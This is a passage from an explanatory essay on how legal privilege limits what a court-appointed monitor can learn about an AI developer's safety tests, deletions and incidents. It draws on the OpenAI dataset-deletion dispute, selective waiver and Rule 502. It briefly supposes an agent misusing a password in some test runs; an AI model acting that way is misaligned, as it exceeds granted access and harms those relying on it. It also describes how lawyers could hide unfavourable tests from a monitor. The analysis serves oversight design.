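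OpenAI's lawyers wrote in March 2024 that the company had deleted the datasets "due to their non-use". In January 2025, lawyers for the authors suing OpenAI questioned Michael Trinh, an in-house lawyer. He said legal counsel had been involved in the decision, and OpenAI's counsel told him not to answer further questions about it. In June OpenAI tried to withdraw the earlier explanation from the record, and by the end of July it said it didn't believe there were any non-privileged reasons for the deletion. In a December filing in *In Re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2025), the authors accused the company of abusing the privilege to block a simple question.

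Magistrate Judge Ona Wang had sided with the authors on 24 November. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Must Disclose Attorney Messages in Copyright Lawsuit* (2025) reported that she ordered OpenAI to turn over its in-house lawyers' communications about the deletion. She found on three grounds that OpenAI had waived, or given up, its privilege: it had disclosed one of the reasons for the deletion, it had kept changing its position, and it had put its good faith at issue by denying that it infringed copyright willfully.

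The company asked the district judge, Sidney Stein, to review the order. At a hearing in January 2026 he said that OpenAI's shifting position was "not a good look", according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Bid to Shield Lawyer Messages Vexes Copyright Judge* (2026). On 6 February he nevertheless set the order aside and rejected all three grounds:

- The phrase about non-use disclosed no legal advice, so it couldn't waive anything.
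- OpenAI had consistently claimed privilege over its lawyers' advice, even if it had described that claim badly.
- Denying an accusation of willfulness is different from claiming to have acted in good faith. OpenAI had promised not to make a good-faith defence.

The authors had also invoked the crime-fraud exception, which removes the protection if there is probable cause to believe that a communication furthered a crime or fraud and was intended to further or conceal it. Wang read a sample of the documents in private and found that the exception didn't apply, partly because the messages came after the alleged piracy. Stein agreed.

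OpenAI won the dispute over its messages, but the authors still obtained some information. The company recovered and produced versions of the datasets, though the authors say they are incomplete. Trinh identified the people involved in the decision and said when they made it. Stein also said OpenAI's counsel had improperly told Trinh not to answer a question about non-privileged facts.

A monitor could find out what the developer had deleted, when, on whose instructions and whether any model had used it. It might never learn why, because a decision that managers make with their lawyers can be hard to separate from the lawyers' advice. The order appointing the monitor could reduce this problem by requiring the developer to write down an operational reason before deleting any training data, rollouts or checkpoints, and to send it to the monitor. The developer could still take legal advice,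 but the monitor would know to question, and perhaps stop, any deletion that had no operational reason.

The delay would be even worse for anyone who has to judge a training run. The authors renewed their request on 31 July 2025, and Stein decided it 190 days later. The hypothetical model's ten-week pre-training run could have finished twice in that time.

### Why showing a document to a monitor may waive protection

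A company's own lawyers can read its privileged documents because they work for the company, but a monitor does not work for the company. A chapter in *The Guide to Monitorships* (Barkow, Barofsky and Perrelli, 2019) calls it well established that no attorney-client privilege exists between a monitor and the company. Most monitorship agreements state this explicitly, even though many monitors are lawyers. The monitor has to be free to tell the government what it finds, which a lawyer's duty to keep the company's secrets would prevent.

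If the developer voluntarily shows the monitor a privileged memo, a court may find that it has waived the privilege by disclosing the memo to an outsider. Customers, shareholders and competitors who sue the developer could then demand the memo too. Work product is somewhat safer, because sharing it usually waives protection only if it goes to an opponent or is likely to reach one. Sharing it with a monitor that reports to prosecutors can easily meet that test. The developer would have a better argument against waiver if a judge had forced it to hand over the document despite its objections.

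Waiving protection for one document does not necessarily waive it for related ones. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 502, a waiver made by disclosure to a federal agency or in a federal case extends to undisclosed material only if the waiver was intentional, the material concerns the same subject, and fairness requires considering the two together. A developer that shows the government one favourable memo and withholds three unfavourable ones on the same subject therefore risks losing protection for all four.

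It is also unclear whether a monitor's own notes are protected. In 1981 a federal court in Texas recognised a "special officer privilege" and kept shareholders from obtaining the work of an officer appointed under a settlement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). A Georgia court had refused to protect similar work two years earlier. Barkow and colleagues explain that the work-product rule seldom applies because a monitor usually starts work after the litigation is over and investigates compliance instead of preparing a case.

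Companies have tried to solve the problem by sharing privileged documents with the government alone, which is called selective waiver. Emery's *The Death of Selective Waiver* traces it to a 1978 decision by the federal appeals court for the Eighth Circuit, which held that a company could give such documents to an agency investigating it and still withhold them from private litigants. The court worried that companies would otherwise stop hiring independent lawyers to investigate their own misconduct.

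Most of the other appeals courts that considered selective waiver had rejected it by 2006, according to Katten's *Proposed FRE 502 and Selective Waiver* (2006). Their main reason was that the privilege exists to make clients candid with their lawyers, while selective waiver would reward candor with the government. They also thought it unfair to let a company choose which of its opponents may read a document. A company under investigation already has strong reasons to cooperate, so it may not need selective waiver as a further incentive.

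An early draft of Rule 502 would have allowed selective waiver across the federal courts. Compliance Week's *Proposed Evidence Rule Leaves GCs Wary* reports that the professional association for company lawyers and others opposed the provision. They feared that prosecutors would demand privileged documents more often if handing them over seemed harmless. The drafters dropped the provision.

### Should a developer be able to withhold safety analysis?

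The case for letting a developer keep its privileged safety analysis from a monitor has four premises:

1. A developer's lawyers can help it follow the law only if they know what its models have done.
2. Staff will tell the lawyers less if they expect a monitor, and perhaps later a jury, to read it.
3. The developer will then get worse advice and make more dangerous mistakes.
4. The monitor can learn the facts without reading the lawyers' files.

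The Supreme Court accepted much the same reasoning in *Upjohn*. The government had argued that fear of liability would make companies consult their lawyers even without privilege. The justices replied that the companies' investigations would still be less thorough. This judgment about how people behave is plausible and fits the earlier worry that staff would write less freely on Slack if a monitor were reading, but the opinion cites no measurements to support it.

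The fourth premise is the weakest when applied to an AI developer. The justices thought the privilege left the tax authorities no worse off than if the conversations with the lawyers had never happened, since the authorities could still question the employees. This doesn't hold if lawyers take over a test that engineers would otherwise have run themselves, because the engineers' test would have left an ordinary record for the monitor to read.

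A developer could exploit these protections without breaking any law. Its lawyers might commission exploratory tests of every checkpoint, ostensibly to assess legal risk, and let the safety team formally repeat only those with reassuring results. The monitor would again see only one clean attempt out of ten. Honest lawyers could produce the same result by routinely advising that all sensitive tests go through them.

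Attorney-client privilege doesn't cover a rollout, because a rollout is a record of what a model did, not a conversation with a lawyer. Work-product protection might cover the results if counsel ordered the test because of a lawsuit, but the monitor could run the test again. The earlier example of 1,000 attempts at a task needed only about 140 accelerator-hours. If the monitor can repeat a test, knowing that the test exists may be nearly as useful as having the results.

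However, repeating the test requires the same checkpoint and a description of the setup, and nobody can repeat an incident. If the only surviving account of what an agent did on an outside system is in a report to counsel, the monitor has the kind of need and hardship for which the work-product rule makes an exception. The rule applies to parties in litigation, and a monitor usually isn't one, so the order should give the monitor the right to request the same exception.

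The developer should therefore be allowed to withhold legal advice and its lawyers' opinions about a case, but not the setup or results of a safety test. Disclosing the setup and results wouldn't reveal what staff told the lawyers in confidence, so the second premise still mostly holds. Some material would still be hard to classify, such as an expert's estimate, commissioned for a trial, of how often a dangerous fault will recur. A neutral reviewer would have to decide how much of such material is fact.

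### Ways to resolve a claim of privilege

| Remedy | What the monitor gets | Protection against other people | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation clause | Whatever the company agrees to share, or a notice to prosecutors that it refused | Unaffected if the company shares only facts | The company decides first what is privileged |
| Log of withheld items | A description of each item and the reason for withholding it | Unaffected | A vague entry can conceal an important test |
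| Factual summary | Events, setups and results without the legal advice | Unaffected if it leaves the advice out | The developer's lawyers choose the facts |
| Neutral reviewer | Anything the reviewer finds is not privileged | Largely preserved if a court appoints the reviewer | Delay; genuine advice stays hidden |
| Order under Rule 502(d) | The privileged document itself, if the developer produces it | Preserved in other cases, if the order holds | Needs a federal case, and its reach is disputed |
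| Statutory shield | The privileged document itself, if the developer produces it | Preserved by law | Congress has not passed one for AI monitors |

Drafters usually start from a cooperation clause like Ericsson's, but other agreements treat privilege differently. Société Générale, the French bank, agreed in 2018 to give prosecutors access only to "non-privileged" records about certain matters. A settlement from the same year, quoted by Barkow and colleagues, barred the settling company from using privilege to stop a consultant from sending material to the SEC. An order for an AI monitor can include such a clause, but it doesn't protect the company against anyone else.

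A log costs little and should be compulsory. For each withheld test, it should give the same details as the complete test list, apart from the results. It should also name the person who ordered the test, the budget that paid for it and everyone who received the results, because those details defeated Capital One's claim. Judges can penalise a party for a bad log. Stein mentions a 2014 case in which a party lost its privilege after submitting a log with too little detail and then adding new claims.

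Stein's ruling also makes factual summaries less risky for developers. If telling an opponent that a dataset was deleted for non-use doesn't waive privilege, then telling a monitor that an agent misused a password in 12 of 1,000 runs shouldn't either. The monitor should also insist on the raw rollouts, since even an accurate summary by the developer's lawyers may leave out the worst run.

When an AI developer withholds documents as privileged, a neutral reviewer can read them, as Wang did with a sample of OpenAI's, and decide whether the monitor may see them. The reviewer would need a deadline of a few days and a technical adviser who can tell a legal risk assessment from a red-team report with a lawyer's name at the top. The reviewer should be someone other than the monitor, because a monitor who read a memo and ruled it privileged would find it hard to forget what it said.

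The remaining two remedies would let the monitor read the memo. Under Rule 502(d), a federal court can order that a disclosure connected with a case it is hearing does not waive privilege in that case or in any other federal or state case. According to the rule's official notes, such an order can cover "quick peek" arrangements, in which one side looks at documents before the other has checked them for privilege. An agreement without a court order binds only the people who sign it.

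Earlier courts sometimes granted similar protection on their own authority. In 2005, the judge supervising a deferred prosecution agreement with the software company Computer Associates protected what the company gave its independent examiner and exempted the examiner from questioning by other litigants. Barkow and colleagues suggest that a Rule 502(d) order might now serve the same purpose for a monitor, but they call this untested.

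The first of two obstacles is that the order needs a pending federal case. A deferred prosecution agreement might qualify because it is filed in court, but a non-prosecution agreement is not filed in court. California's suit against OpenAI is in state court, where a judge would have to rely on state law, and federal courts might not respect the result.

The other obstacle is that Rule 502 may not permit selective waiver, in which a developer shows a memo to the monitor but keeps it privileged against everyone else. The rule's wording seems broad enough to allow this, but McGuireWoods quotes the legislation's sponsor as telling Congress that the rule gave courts no basis for letting parties agree to a selective waiver. After a judge approved a Rule 502 agreement between the SEC and Bank of America, Crowell & Moring's *Mitigating the Risk of Subject-Matter Waiver When Disclosing Privileged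 Materials* suggested that the agreement reduced the risk of losing privilege over related documents. It remained unclear whether the documents the bank had handed over would stay privileged against others, so a cautious developer would not rely on such an agreement to protect its most damaging memo.

Banks have a firmer guarantee under section 1828(x) of title 12 of the United States Code. A bank that gives privileged information to a banking regulator in the course of supervision keeps its privilege against everyone else, an arrangement called selective waiver. The statute covers disclosures to federal banking agencies, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, state bank supervisors and foreign banking authorities. It doesn't mention private monitors, and it doesn't itself require a bank to disclose anything.

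Congress could pass a similar law for AI developers, but the law would have to name monitors as well as officials. Root proposes a broader privilege that would protect communications among any corporate monitor, the company and the government. She acknowledges that it could reduce public disclosure, obstruct private lawsuits and tempt a monitor to shield misconduct. A law modelled on the banking statute would avoid some of these problems because it would preserve an existing privilege without creating a new one for all communications between the monitor and the company. A state could pass its own version, but federal courts apply federal privilege law to federal claims and might not honour it.

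Until such a law exists, the drafters of an order can avoid many of these disputes by deciding in advance which tests are ordinary business. The order could list the safety tests the developer must run on each checkpoint and after each serious incident, and require the developer to send the setup and raw results straight to the monitor. The developer would then have to run those tests whether or not anyone sued, so under the reasoning in *Capital One* it would have little basis for calling them work product.
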